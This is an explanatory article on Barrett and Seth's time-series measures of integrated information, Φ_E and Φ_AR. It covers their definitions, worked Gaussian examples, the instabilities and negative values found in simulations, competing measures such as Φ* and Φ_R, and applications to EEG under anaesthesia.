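# Φ_E and Φ_AR, Barrett and Seth's measures of integrated information for time-series data

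## Integrated information theory and the definitions of Φ_E and Φ_AR

Φ_E and Φ_AR are two measures of integrated information, which is the information that a system of interacting parts carries as a whole, beyond what the parts carry separately. Barrett and Seth introduced both in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* (2011) so that researchers could compute integrated information from time series, which are signals sampled at regular intervals, such as electrode voltages or the activity of units in a simulated network. The symbol Φ (phi) comes from integrated information theory (IIT), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness.

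Integrated information theory (IIT) claims that consciousness is integrated information. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) argued that an experience is informative because it rules out a vast number of others the person might have had, and integrated because it is a single scene that cannot be split into independent halves. In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) used a digital camera to illustrate information without integration. Its idealised sensor has a million light-sensitive diodes, each either on or off, so any one picture amounts to a million bits. But the diodes do not affect one another, so cutting the chip into single diodes would not change how the camera performs. The integrated information of the sensor as a whole is therefore zero.

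A theory that equates the amount of consciousness with an amount of something physical needs a way to calculate that amount. Otherwise nobody can check whether an anaesthetised brain has less of it than a waking one. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) also want the mathematics for testing whether the theory is self-consistent and for working out whether beings unlike humans are conscious. The definition of Φ has changed between versions of IIT, and Barrett and Seth started from the 2008 definition.

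### Entropy, mutual information and two properties of systems

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty about the outcome of something random. If outcome x has probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin none. (Bits come from logarithms to base 2. Barrett and Seth use natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

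Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one thing on learning another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. It is zero when X and Y are unrelated, and it is symmetric: Y reduces uncertainty about X by exactly as much as X reduces uncertainty about Y. Take X to be the state of a system some steps ago and Y its state now, and the result is the time-delayed mutual information, the basic ingredient of everything below.

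A system is Markovian if its future depends only on its present state, and not also on its earlier history. A board game in which each move depends on the current square and a die is Markovian. A series of photographs of a swinging pendulum is not, because it takes an earlier photograph as well as the current one to tell which way the pendulum is moving. Recordings of brains are usually not Markovian either. A system is stationary if its statistics do not change over time. The first minute of a recording then has the same averages, variances and correlations as the last, apart from sampling error.

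### Φ_DM, the measure of 2008

Barrett and Seth use Φ_DM, for "discrete/Markov", to denote Balduzzi and Tononi's Φ. It is defined for systems whose elements have a finite number of possible states, usually on and off, and no memory beyond one step.

The calculation starts with every possible past state being equally likely. This is the maximum entropy distribution, and it represents complete ignorance of the system's past. One then uses the system's rules to work out which past states could have produced its current state. Balduzzi and Tononi's example is three logic gates, each of which turns on only if the other two were both on a moment earlier. There are eight possible past states, so the initial uncertainty is 3 bits. If only the third gate is now on, just one past state could have led there, and the system has generated 3 bits of information. If all three gates are off, four past states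 could have led there, and it has generated 1 bit.

The next step is to cut the system into parts and repeat the calculation for each part alone, treating whatever reaches it from outside as noise. Effective information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the distribution of past states specified by the whole and the one specified by the parts independently. Suppose four elements form two separate pairs, and the elements within each pair copy each other. The whole system generates 4 bits and each pair generates 2 bits by itself, so the effective information across a cut between the pairs is zero. Across a cut that breaks up both pairs, it is 4 bits. Only the cut between the pairs shows that the system is really two systems. Φ is therefore defined at the weakest link, the cut at which the parts are most nearly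 independent.

One theoretical reason Φ_DM cannot be applied to recordings is that voltages and most other measured signals are continuous, and a continuous variable that can take any real value has no unique maximum entropy distribution. Its entropy can always be increased by spreading its probability over a wider range. Limiting the range would give a unique maximum, and so would fixing the mean and variance, in which case the Gaussian distribution has the highest entropy. But Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective*, point out that no principle determines which constraints to impose.

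The other obstacle is memory, because in a non-Markovian system the future depends on more than the most recent state. For a Markovian system, it is enough to assume that all possible previous states were equally likely. Without the Markov property, one also has to assume something about earlier states. Barrett and Seth list three options: make all the past states random and independent of one another, set all but the latest to zero, or randomise one past state and use a model of the system to fill in the others. These can give different answers, and they saw no way to choose among them.

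Φ_DM is difficult to compute in practice, even from a recording of discrete, memoryless elements. As Oizumi and colleagues note, the calculation requires the probability of every transition from every possible state, including states that the system never enters during the recording. Twenty neurons that are each either silent or firing have more than a million joint states.

### Φ_E: the same comparison with the observed past

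Averaged over all present states, the effective information behind Φ_DM equals the mutual information between the whole system's past and present, minus the sum of the same quantity for its parts. Barrett and Seth kept this difference but replaced the hypothetical distribution of past states with the empirical one, which is how often the system was actually in each state. The E in Φ_E stands for "empirical". Because Φ_E requires no assumptions about unvisited states, it can handle continuous variables and systems with long memories.

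The definition has three steps. Let X be the system, and cut it into two parts, M1 and M2. The effective information across this cut is

φ(M1, M2) = I(X_past; X_now) − I(M1_past; M1_now) − I(M2_past; M2_now),

where "past" means a fixed number of time steps ago. Now do this for every way of cutting the system in two, and divide each result by a normalising factor, the smaller of the two parts' entropies:

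K(M1, M2) = min{H(M1), H(M2)}.

The cut with the smallest value of φ/K is the minimum information bipartition, or MIB. Finally, go back to the undivided quantity at that cut:

Φ_E = φ(MIB).

The factor K, the two-part case of the factor Balduzzi and Tononi used, corrects for the fact that uneven cuts lose little information almost by construction. If one element is separated from a system of eight, the remaining seven generate nearly as much information as all eight did. Minimising φ without the correction would nearly always select a cut of this kind, making Φ trivially small for almost any system. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, explain the choice of K by the fact that two parts cannot share more information than the entropy of the smaller one. Dividing by K therefore gives the loss roughly as a proportion of the most the cut could lose.

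Suppose that cutting off one element loses 0.10 nats, with K equal to 1, and cutting the system in half loses 0.20 nats, with K equal to 4. Dividing each loss by K gives 0.10 and 0.05, so the even cut is the MIB and Φ_E is 0.20. Φ_E is the larger of the two losses here because the MIB is the cut with the smallest loss relative to K.

The ratio is used only to choose the partition, because IIT treats Φ as a quantity of information that a system really has, and a ratio is not a quantity of information. As a result, Φ_E can jump when two cuts have nearly equal ratios but very different losses. The preprint *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) still normalises to find the minimum partition and then reports the absolute value across it.

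K has a further weakness with continuous data, because the entropy of a continuous variable, called differential entropy, changes with the variable's scale and can be negative, as *JIDT* (2014), a paper on a software toolkit for such calculations, points out. Mutual information has neither problem, so changing the units leaves every φ the same but alters every K, and this can change which cut is the MIB. A Gaussian voltage with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts has an entropy of about 3.7 nats in microvolts and about −10.1 nats in volts. When K is negative, choosing the smallest ratio of φ to K favours a strong link instead of a weak one. Rescaling every signal to unit variance fixes the units, but this is a convention, not part of the definition. Oizumi and colleagues doubted more generally whether a factor designed for discrete states suits continuous ones.

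Barrett and Seth also had to choose between measuring the information lost by cutting the system in two and measuring the uncertainty gained. These quantities are equal under the maximum entropy distribution used for Φ_DM, but under the empirical distribution they differ by the mutual information between the two parts at a single moment. Measuring uncertainty gives a second measure, written with a tilde over the Φ, which Mediano and colleagues regard as an equally valid successor to the 2008 measure. Barrett and Seth preferred Φ_E because it directly expresses the idea of the whole minus the sum of the parts.

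Later papers label the measures differently. Mediano and colleagues write plain Φ for Φ_E and Φ_2008 for Φ_DM. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* instead uses Φ_2008 for the whole-minus-parts measure it computes from brain recordings.

### The recipe for Gaussian data

Estimating mutual information from scratch means estimating the full joint distribution of all the signals at two moments, and the data this takes soon exceed any realistic recording as the number of signals grows. For Gaussian signals there is a shortcut, since variances and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution completely apart from its mean, and the mean has no effect on information. Write Σ(X) for the covariance matrix of the system, the table that holds the variance of each signal and the covariance of each pair. Then

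I(X_past; X_now) = ½ log [det Σ(X) / det Σ(X_past | X_now)].

The determinant, det, condenses a covariance matrix into one number, a kind of overall variance for several signals at once. The numerator is this overall variance for the past state before one knows the present, and the denominator is what remains afterwards. The remaining part is the partial covariance:

Σ(X_past | X_now) = Σ(X) − Σ(X_past, X_now) Σ(X)⁻¹ Σ(X_past, X_now)ᵀ,

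where Σ(X_past, X_now) holds the covariances between past and present values, and ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. The normalising factor comes from the same matrices. For a part with n signals the entropy is ½ log [(2πe)ⁿ det Σ(M)], and K is the smaller of the two values.

To compute Φ_E from a recording one therefore

1. estimates the covariance matrix of the signals and the matrix of covariances between past and present values;
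2. works out the partial covariance and the mutual information for the whole system;
3. does the same for both parts of every bipartition, using the corresponding blocks of the two matrices;
4. finds the bipartition with the smallest φ/K and reports its φ.

In a simple system of two signals, each equals half of the other's previous value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Each signal settles to a variance of 4/3, and the two are uncorrelated at any one moment. Knowing the present reduces the variance of each past value from 4/3 to 1. The covariance determinants are then 16/9 and 1, so the mutual information between the whole system's past and present is ½ log (16/9), or about 0.288 nats. Neither signal's present carries information about its own previous value, because that value affected only the other signal. The parts therefore contribute nothing, and Φ_E is 0.288 nats. If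 each signal instead follows half of its own previous value, the whole still carries 0.288 nats, but each part now carries 0.144 and Φ_E falls to zero. Φ_E thus depends on where the information about the past is held as well as on how much there is.

When researchers know the equations of a system they do not need a recording. Suppose that the present state is a matrix of connection strengths A times the previous state, plus noise E. The covariance matrix then satisfies

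Σ(X) = A Σ(X) Aᵀ + Σ(E),

which standard software solves, and for a lag of one step the covariances between past and present are Σ(X)Aᵀ. Models with longer delays fit the same scheme once one stacks several successive states into a single longer vector.

### Φ_AR: prediction error in place of entropy

Many signals are not Gaussian. Barrett and Seth mention the combined spiking of populations of neurons, which tends to follow an exponential distribution. Φ_E is still defined for such data, but the shortcut no longer computes it. Their second measure, Φ_AR ("auto-regressive" Φ), is the quantity the shortcut computes instead.

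The answer comes from linear regression. Predict the past state from the present one with the best linear formula,

X_past = a + B·X_now + R,

where a is a constant, B a matrix of coefficients and R the residual, the part of the past that the prediction misses. Do the same for each part, predicting its past from its own present only. Then define

φ_AR = ½ log [det Σ(X) / det Σ(R_X)] − ½ log [det Σ(M1) / det Σ(R_1)] − ½ log [det Σ(M2) / det Σ(R_2)],

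where R_X, R_1 and R_2 are the residuals for the whole and the two parts. Choose the cut with the Gaussian formula for K, as before, and Φ_AR is the value of φ_AR there. It measures how far the present of the whole system predicts its past better than the parts' separate predictions do. In the example of the two signals that drive each other, the present of each explains a quarter of the variance of the other's past. That is worth ½ log (1/0.75), or 0.14 nats, and there are two such predictions. (The prediction runs backwards in time only by convention. Predicting the present from the past gives the same value.)

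The covariance of the regression residual always equals the partial covariance. The best coefficients are B = Σ(X_past, X_now) Σ(X)⁻¹, and subtracting the prediction they give and taking the covariance of the remainder produces the partial covariance formula term by term. This algebra holds for any distribution, so the four-step recipe yields Φ_AR for any stationary data without fitting a regression. The logarithm of a determinant gives the entropy of a Gaussian variable, but in general not of other variables. The recipe therefore also yields Φ_E when the data are Gaussian, and the two measures are then exactly equal.

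Φ_E and Φ_AR can differ when the data are not Gaussian. For example, a signal's size may carry over from one moment to the next while its sign is random each time. A large value now means that a large value probably came before, so there is mutual information between past and present. But the positive and negative values cancel, so the best-fitting straight line is flat and linear prediction gains nothing. If two signals drove each other's size in this way, Φ_E would be positive and Φ_AR would be zero. A researcher who applies the Gaussian formula to covariances from real recordings has therefore computed Φ_AR, even if the result is labelled Φ_E. The software that Barrett and Seth published with their paper has one function that computes Φ_E from the equations of a Gaussian model and another that computes Φ_AR from data.

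### Conditions on the data

When computed from a recording, both measures require stationary data, because the covariances are averages over time and mean little if the statistics drift. Researchers can often bring neural signals closer to stationarity by removing slow trends, analysing changes between successive samples, or dividing the recording into short windows. No preprocessing removes the trade-off in segment length, however. Mediano and colleagues observe that a long segment is unlikely to have constant statistics, while in a short one the system may not have visited all the states it would eventually reach. The system must also be stochastic, meaning that its behaviour is at least partly random.

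The researcher must also choose the time lag. Φ_E at a lag of one sample is a different quantity from Φ_E at a lag of ten, and the definition does not specify which to use. Unlike Φ_DM, Φ_E remains well defined for a system with memory, but it relates the present to only one past moment, not to the system's whole history.

Finally, Barrett and Seth considered only cuts into two parts, a restriction already standard for Φ_DM, to save computing time. Eight signals can be divided into two parts in 127 ways, but into two or more parts in 4,139 ways. The number of two-part cuts still roughly doubles with each added signal, reaching 524,287 for twenty signals.

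## Simulated networks and the failures they exposed

Barrett and Seth tested their measures on simulated networks, where one can calculate the true value from the equations and compare it with estimates from data. Each network had eight elements. At each time step, an element's value was the sum of the previous values of the elements connected to it, each multiplied by a connection strength, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, independent across elements. For each network they ran 10 trials of 3,000 time points and 10 of 10,000, always with a lag of one step. They also computed Φ_AR from 10 trials with exponentially distributed noise.

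| Network | True Φ_E (nats) | Mean estimate of Φ_E, 3,000 points | Mean Φ_AR, exponential noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open chain | 0.0323 | 0.037 | 0.038 (9 trials), 0.031 (1) |
| One-way ring | 0.0645 | 0.063 | 0.061 |
| Two-way ring | 0.1283 | 0.122 | 0.125 |
| All-to-all | 0.0795 | 0.072 | 0.073 |
| Two-way ring with short-cuts, "1(g)" | 0.1266 | 0.128 (6 trials), 0.093 (4) | 0.129 (7), 0.101 (3) |
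| Bred, fixed connection strengths | 0.2502 | 0.244 | 0.245 (9), 0.128 (1) |
| Bred, variable connection strengths | 0.2965 | 0.291 | 0.287 (7), 0.142 (3) |

The doubling from chain to one-way ring to two-way ring comes from the minimum number of connections that must be broken to cut the network in two, which is one for a chain, two for a one-way ring and four for a two-way ring. All connections in these networks have strength 0.25, and one such connection carries about 0.032 nats. Adding long-range short-cuts, which turn a ring into a "small-world" network, did not raise Φ_E, although small-world networks would score higher on many measures of network complexity.

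The last two networks came from a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly keeps the best candidates in a population and alters them at random. Barrett and Seth ran it 20 times under each of two rules, with 30 networks per population and 200 generations per run. Under the "fixed" rule, every element had two incoming connections of strength 0.25. The winning network therefore had the same number and strength of connections as the two-way ring, but its Φ_E was nearly twice as high. Under the "variable" rule, an element could have any number of incoming connections of equal strength, as long as their strengths added up to 0.5.

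Both of the highest-scoring networks had irregular wiring, which Barrett and Seth considered consistent with the idea that integrated information needs parts that both differ and interact. The evidence for this is thin, because a plain one-way ring with connections of strength 0.5 also satisfies the variable rule and has a Φ_E of log(4/3), or 0.288 nats. The highest-scoring network under that rule has a Φ_E only about 3 per cent higher.

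The results for Φ_AR are also weaker support for using it on non-Gaussian data than they look. Φ_AR depends only on covariances, which in a linear network depend on the connections and the variance of the noise, not on the shape of its distribution. Barrett and Seth took Φ_AR's insensitivity to exponential noise as support for such use, but that noise had the same variance as the Gaussian noise, so the true Φ_AR could not have changed. A harder test would have compared Φ_AR with Φ_E for the same exponentially driven network.

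The simulations showed that the method can recover the correct value from a few thousand data points and identify the right timescale. In a network whose present state depended on its last three states, Φ_E peaked at a lag of two steps.

### Two cuts, two answers

In network 1(g) the estimates did not scatter around the true value. They fell into two groups, one near 0.128 and the other near 0.093. The cause is the rule that the MIB is the cut with the smallest φ/K. Two cuts of this network are almost tied:

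| Cut | φ/K | φ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Four elements and four | 0.0213 | 0.1266 |
| Five elements and three | 0.0218 | 0.0966 |

The even cut is the true MIB, so the true Φ_E is 0.1266. But the ratios differ by only about 2 per cent, so a small sampling error can reverse their order, which lowers the estimate by about a quarter. More data did not help at the lengths Barrett and Seth tried. Six trials in ten landed near the true value with 3,000 points, but only four in ten did with 10,000. The problem also affected networks other than 1(g). One of the ten longer trials of the fixed-strength winner gave 0.125 instead of about 0.25, and three of the ten Φ_AR trials of the variable-strength winner gave about half the usual value.

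Φ_E can jump even when an unlimited recording removes all sampling error. Barrett and Seth gradually weakened one connection in the fixed-strength winner, whose two best cuts have ratios of 0.0421 and 0.0424. At a certain strength, the uneven cut became the MIB and Φ_E fell abruptly, although the network's behaviour had changed only slightly. They also compared Φ_E with the 2008 measure Φ_DM, which they had extended to continuous signals. The two measures agreed closely for the other networks, but for this one the extended Φ_DM was 0.1254, half of Φ_E, because it was calculated across the uneven cut.

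Barrett and Seth concluded that the instability "undercuts ascription of physical meaning" to Φ. At the time, IIT treated integrated information as a fundamental property of the world, like mass or charge. But the value of Φ depends partly on the normalisation factor K, which nobody has derived from anything more basic. For continuous signals, K changes even with the units. The objection applies to every version of Φ that uses a normalised search, including IIT's later causal Φ.

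### How the whole can carry less than its parts

A second failure, unrelated to K, appears in a system of two nodes, which can be cut in only one way. Oizumi and colleagues studied a model in which each node's new value is 0.4 times its own previous value, plus 0.4 times the other's, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The noise in the two nodes has correlation c, as if part of it came from a common source.

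The easiest way to analyse this system is through the sum S of the two nodes and the difference between them. The difference is pure noise and carries no information about the past. The sum follows

S_now = 0.8 S_past + noise,

so its correlation with its own past is 0.8. The whole system therefore carries −½ log(1 − 0.8²) = 0.511 nats. This holds at every c below 1, because correlated noise increases the variance of the sum without changing how well the sum predicts itself.

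The nodes taken singly behave differently. The variance of the sum is

Var(S) = 2(1 + c) / 0.36.

Each node has a variance of 1 + 0.16 Var(S) and a covariance of 0.2 Var(S) with its own past. The node's correlation with its past, r, is the covariance divided by the variance, and the node carries −½ log(1 − r²) nats of information about its past.

With independent noise (c = 0), Var(S) is 5.56, each node's variance is 1.89 and the covariance is 1.11. r is therefore 0.588, and each node carries 0.212 nats, for a total of 0.425. Φ_E is 0.511 − 0.425 = 0.086 nats.

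With c = 0.9, Var(S) rises to 10.56, each node's variance to 2.69 and the covariance to 2.11. This gives r = 0.785, so each node carries 0.479 nats, for a sum of 0.958. Φ_E is therefore 0.511 − 0.958 = −0.447 nats. Φ_E changes sign near c = 0.15 and approaches −0.511 as c approaches 1. Because the system is Gaussian, Φ_AR takes the same values.

The failure comes from double counting. When the noise is strongly correlated, the two nodes are nearly copies of each other, so either one predicts nearly as much as both together. This shared information is included once in the total for the whole, but Φ_E subtracts it twice, once for each part. *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) gives the simplest example, two bits that always equal each other and never change. The pair carries one bit of information about its past, and so does each bit alone, so the integrated information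 is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit.

Barrett and Seth had not encountered this because, as Oizumi and colleagues point out, none of their simulations included noise that was correlated between elements. The omission matters because signals from real systems often share unrecorded inputs.

The two-node system illustrates another of Barrett and Seth's objections, that Φ depends on the choice of coordinates. The sum and difference of the two nodes contain the same information about the system as the nodes themselves. But if a researcher records the sum and difference instead, the sum alone carries 0.511 nats, the difference carries none, and Φ_E is zero for every value of c.

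### Can a negative value mean anything?

Mediano and colleagues partly defend negative values. They suggest reading Φ_E as "net synergy". Synergy is information available only from the parts in combination, and redundancy is information that each part supplies separately. A negative value then means that redundancy outweighs synergy, which is not paradoxical. A positive value still shows that the whole predicts better than the parts do, but a zero or negative value does not rule this out.

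Subtracting the parts from the whole is a reasonable way to describe a system's dynamics, but it does not help much with measuring integration, because redundancy can cancel synergy. In *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, Griffith and Koch (2012) constructed an example in which two sources predict a two-bit target. Both sources hold a copy of the target's first bit, and the second bit indicates whether two further bits, one in each source, differ. The sources together supply 2 bits and each alone supplies 1, so the whole minus the parts is zero despite a full bit of synergy. Redundancy can also lower a value that stays positive, and the value alone does not show that this has happened.

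Oizumi and colleagues require a measure of integrated information to be non-negative and no greater than the information carried by the whole system. Φ_DM satisfies both conditions, but Φ_E can be negative. One later correction, Φ_R, keeps Barrett and Seth's formula and adds back the redundancy that it subtracts twice. Other corrections start from a different formula.

### Two measures that stay above zero

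Barrett and Seth's alternative measure, written with a tilde, is stochastic interaction, which the mathematician Nihat Ay had introduced earlier, outside IIT. It equals φ plus the mutual information between the two parts at a single moment, and Tegmark shows that this sum is never negative. It measures how far the system's real behaviour is from the best approximation in which the parts evolve separately.

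The drawback is that stochastic interaction can exceed the upper limit. Suppose the two nodes have no connections, not even to themselves, but receive noise with a correlation of 0.9. The system carries no information about its past, yet its stochastic interaction is 0.830 nats. Tegmark considers it debatable whether this should count as integration, because no information flows between the parts but shared information flows into both. This ambiguity is a problem for brain recordings, where a common input from outside the recorded area would look like integration within it.

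Φ* ("phi star"), which Oizumi and colleagues proposed, satisfies both limits. It treats the present state as a message that a decoder uses to estimate the past state. A decoder that uses the system's true probabilities extracts all the information the whole carries. A second decoder uses a false model in which each part depends only on its own past. This is called "mismatched decoding", and Φ* is the amount of information lost by using the false model. The second decoder extracts at least zero information and at most as much as the first, so Φ* always lies between zero and the information of the whole. If the parts are identical, ignoring one of them loses no information, so Φ* is zero.

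For the two connected nodes, the measures compare as follows, in nats:

| | c = 0 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Information carried by the whole | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Φ_E | 0.086 | −0.447 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.211 | 0.861 |
| Φ* | 0.147 | 0.001 |

Only Φ* behaves as desired as the nodes become copies of each other. But it is harder to interpret because it does not reduce to a sum of entropies and mutual informations. It is also harder to compute because each value requires a search over a parameter that sets how much weight the mistaken decoder gives its model. When Mediano and colleagues reviewed Φ*, there was no method for computing it on continuous data of arbitrary distribution. They also found an error in the Gaussian formula that Oizumi and colleagues originally gave, although the original simulations were correct. Φ* leaves open which cut to use, and Oizumi and colleagues had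 no firm theoretical basis for choosing a normalising factor.

### Six measures on the same networks

Mediano and colleagues compared Φ_E, stochastic interaction, Φ* and three other measures. Integrated synergy, ψ, counts only the synergistic information about the future. Geometric integrated information, Φ_G, is the distance from the system to the nearest model in which no part influences another, though the parts may still be correlated. Causal density is how much, on average, one part's past improves the prediction of another part once the rest of the system's past is known.

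To avoid the problems with K, they considered only cuts into equal halves and did not normalise. For eight elements, this leaves 35 of the 127 possible cuts. They varied the coupling strength and the noise correlation, compared six fixed wiring diagrams, and averaged over 50 random networks at each combination of connection density and noise correlation. All the networks were linear and Gaussian.

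The table gives some of the mathematical properties they list and each measure's ranking of the six diagrams, from highest to lowest. The letters stand for the all-to-all network (A), the bred networks with fixed (B) and variable (C) strengths, the two-way ring (D), the ring with shortcuts (E) and the one-way ring (F).

| Measure | Never negative | Never exceeds the whole's information | Method for any continuous data | Ranking |
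|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ_E | no | yes | yes | F C B E D A |
| Stochastic interaction | yes | no | yes | C F B D E A |
| ψ | yes | yes | no | F C D E B A |
| Φ* | yes | yes | no | F C B E D A |
| Φ_G | yes | yes | no | F C D E B A |
| Causal density | yes | yes | yes | C F B D E A |

The rankings look similar, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that Φ measures complexity. Four of the six measures put the one-way ring first, though it is about as simple as a network can be. It had come near the bottom in 2011 because the connection strengths were set differently. Every connection in both rings then had strength 0.25, so an element in the one-way ring received half as much input as one in the two-way ring. Mediano and colleagues scaled each network to the same overall coupling strength, which gives the one-way ring single connections of 0.9 and the two-way ring pairs of 0.45. A connection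 of 0.9 in the one-way ring carries 0.83 nats, and any cut breaks at least two of them. A claim that one wiring diagram integrates more information than another therefore means little unless one knows how the connection strengths were matched.

The agreement also broke down when the noise correlation changed, and Φ_E was the only measure whose ranking of the networks was not robust to this. In the random networks, Φ_E tended to fall as the elements became more correlated, whereas ψ, Φ*, Φ_G and causal density were highest at intermediate correlation, where one would expect a system to combine integration with independence among its parts. Φ_E was negative for some networks, but not for the variable-strength winner from 2011. Mediano, Seth and Barrett called the behaviour of Φ_E "erratic" across their simulations and thought this undermined its prospects for use on real data. Φ_E behaved even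 more erratically when they allowed every two-part cut, so the verdict is not an artefact of restricting the search to equal halves.

They recommended further work on ψ, Φ* and causal density, the three measures that fell with noise correlation and rose with coupling strength in the two-node system. Causal density is the easiest of the three to apply, but it adds up influences between parts rather than comparing a whole with its parts. ψ is closest to the original idea, but its value depends on the definition of redundancy, which researchers have not agreed on. Griffith's *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) proposes four more measures based on synergy.

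## Brain recordings and the corrected measure Φ_R

Barrett and Seth simulated networks of eight elements whose statistics never changed. Brains have many more elements, and their statistics do change, so a researcher who wants Φ_E or Φ_AR from a recording must first find stretches of signal that are roughly stationary. Kim, Hudetz and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the Integrated Information Measure Phi from High-Density Electroencephalography*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from the scalp. They took two minutes of signal from each state of wakefulness or anaesthesia and cut them into six-second windows. At 500 samples per second, a window has 3,000 points, as many as Barrett and Seth's shorter trials. But successive EEG samples closely resemble each other. The slowest band they analysed goes up to 4 cycles per second, so a window contains at most 24 cycles,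 and its 3,000 points give much less precise estimates of the covariances than 3,000 simulated points would.

The amount of data needed also grows with the number of signals. Computing Φ_AR requires estimating 100 separate variances and covariances for eight signals and 15,050 for a hundred. If a recording has no more time points than signals, the determinant of the estimated covariance matrix is zero and the formula cannot be used.

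Merging signals reduces the number of possible cuts. Antonopoulos, Fokas and Bountis (2015), in *Dynamical Complexity in the C.elegans Neural Network*, simulated 277 neurons of a nematode worm and averaged them into six groups before computing Φ_AR, which left only 31 cuts. To make the signals stationary, they subtracted the mean, took logarithms to even out the variance and removed silent periods. Φ_AR for the neurons' membrane potential was highest when the links between groups were weak, but Φ_AR for a fast ion current in the same simulations was highest when those links were strong. Φ_AR values computed from different variables recorded from the same neurons may therefore rank the same states differently.

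### Shortening the search for the weakest link

The number of two-part cuts grows from 127 for eight channels to about 6 × 10²⁹ for a hundred. A computer that tested a billion cuts per second would take about 20 trillion years to find the MIB among a hundred channels.

Toker and Sommer (2016), in *Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition*, avoided the search by computing Φ_AR across a different partition. They correlated every pair of signals, kept the strongest correlations as links, and divided the resulting network into modules, which are groups with more internal links than chance would produce. A fast standard algorithm does this by looking for the division with the highest modularity,

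Q = (1/2m) Σ [A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m] δ_ij,

where the sum runs over all pairs of signals i and j. A_ij is 1 if the two have a link and 0 otherwise, k_i is the number of links that signal i has, and m is the total number of links. The subtracted term is the number of links to expect between i and j by chance, and δ_ij is 1 if they are in the same module and 0 if not. Φ_AR then compares the whole with these modules, of which there may be more than two.

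Calculating Φ_AR across the modules took less than five seconds for even the largest networks Toker and Sommer tried, but the result does not approximate Φ_AR at the MIB. Across 15 random networks of 12 elements, the correlation between the two values was 0.59, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Toker and Sommer also tested whether each measure fell when they cut all connections between two halves of a network, for each of the 462 ways to halve it. Φ_AR across the modules detected the damage more reliably than Φ_AR across the MIB, and so did Φ_AR with every element as its own part. Causal density did better than any of them. The test supports using the modular version to detect lost connections, but not as a substitute for the value across the weakest link, which IIT's definition requires.

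Toker and Sommer (2019), in *Information integration in large brain networks*, returned to searching for the MIB itself. They again started with the correlations between signals, but applied a range of thresholds and proposed a cut at each one using spectral clustering, which favours groups of similar size. They then computed normalised Φ_G, the geometric measure, for every proposed cut and kept the cut with the lowest value. Because they used Φ_G, it remains unknown how often the method would find the MIB for Φ_AR.

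In simulated networks of 14 or 16 elements, the method found the exact MIB in 95 of 100 cases. It did less well on sets of 14 electrodes from the cortex of two macaques, finding the exact MIB in 67 of 112 cases in one animal and 46 of 112 in the other, although the normalised value was off by no more than 0.0002 bits on average. No one can check the answer for all 125 electrodes. In one of the animals, another search that ran for ten days found two cuts slightly better than the method's. These two had the same normalised value but divided the cortex quite differently, so near-ties like those that made Φ_E jump in simulations seem to occur in real brains.

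### Anaesthesia in the EEG

Kim and colleagues instead reduced the size of the system by drawing 600 random sets of eight channels from the 96 usable ones. They searched every division of each set into two parts and averaged the results. Repeating the random draw changed the average by less than 1 per cent. Because the average describes small samples of the scalp rather than the whole EEG, they interpreted only its changes between states.

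Kim and colleagues called their measure auto-regressive Φ, but the formula they printed is for stochastic interaction, which also counts correlations between the parts at a single moment. The difference matters for EEG because the head conducts electricity, so one source of voltage reaches many electrodes at once and correlates them without an exchange of information. The researchers hoped to limit this effect by choosing channels from across the head and subtracting the values from shuffled data. But shuffling each channel separately also destroys the shared voltages, so the subtraction cannot remove their contribution.

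Of the study's 19 volunteers, ten received ketamine and nine received propofol followed by isoflurane. Under both regimens, the measure was lower in the alpha band (8 to 13 cycles per second) when volunteers were unresponsive than when they were awake, but higher in three of the other four bands (delta, theta and gamma). Even in the alpha band, the measure did not return to its starting level when volunteers began to respond again.

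Deep isoflurane anaesthesia made the EEG of five volunteers alternate between bursts of activity and near silence. The measure was close to zero during the silences, but in the alpha band it was about as high during the bursts as in wakefulness. Kim and colleagues concluded that the measure alone could not distinguish all the states. The Gaussian formula gave a similar pattern, but it is algebraically the same as the auto-regressive formula, so this is not an independent check.

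### Counting redundancy once

Φ_R corrects the double counting that can make Φ_E negative. It comes from integrated information decomposition, which Pedro Mediano, Fernando Rosas and colleagues developed. They divide the information that two parts X and Y carry into four kinds: redundant, synergistic, unique to X and unique to Y. Information can stay the same kind or change kind between past and present, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 terms. For example, information that only X carried may later be available only from Y, which counts as a transfer.

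The information that X carries about its own past consists of four of these terms:

- unique to X at both times;
- unique to X, then redundant;
- redundant, then unique to X;
- redundant at both times.

The list for Y is the same with Y in place of X. Information that is redundant at both times is on both lists, and this is what Φ_E subtracts twice. Subtracting the parts from the whole leaves the seven terms that involve synergy and the two transfers, minus the persistent redundancy. Φ_R adds that redundancy back:

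Φ_R = Φ_E + Red.

To compute Red one needs a definition of redundancy, and researchers have proposed many. In *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* (2026), Andrea Luppi and colleagues used the smallest of four lagged mutual informations:

Red = min{I(X_past; X_now), I(X_past; Y_now), I(Y_past; X_now), I(Y_past; Y_now)}.

The idea is that information present in both parts at both times cannot exceed what either part's past tells about either part's present.

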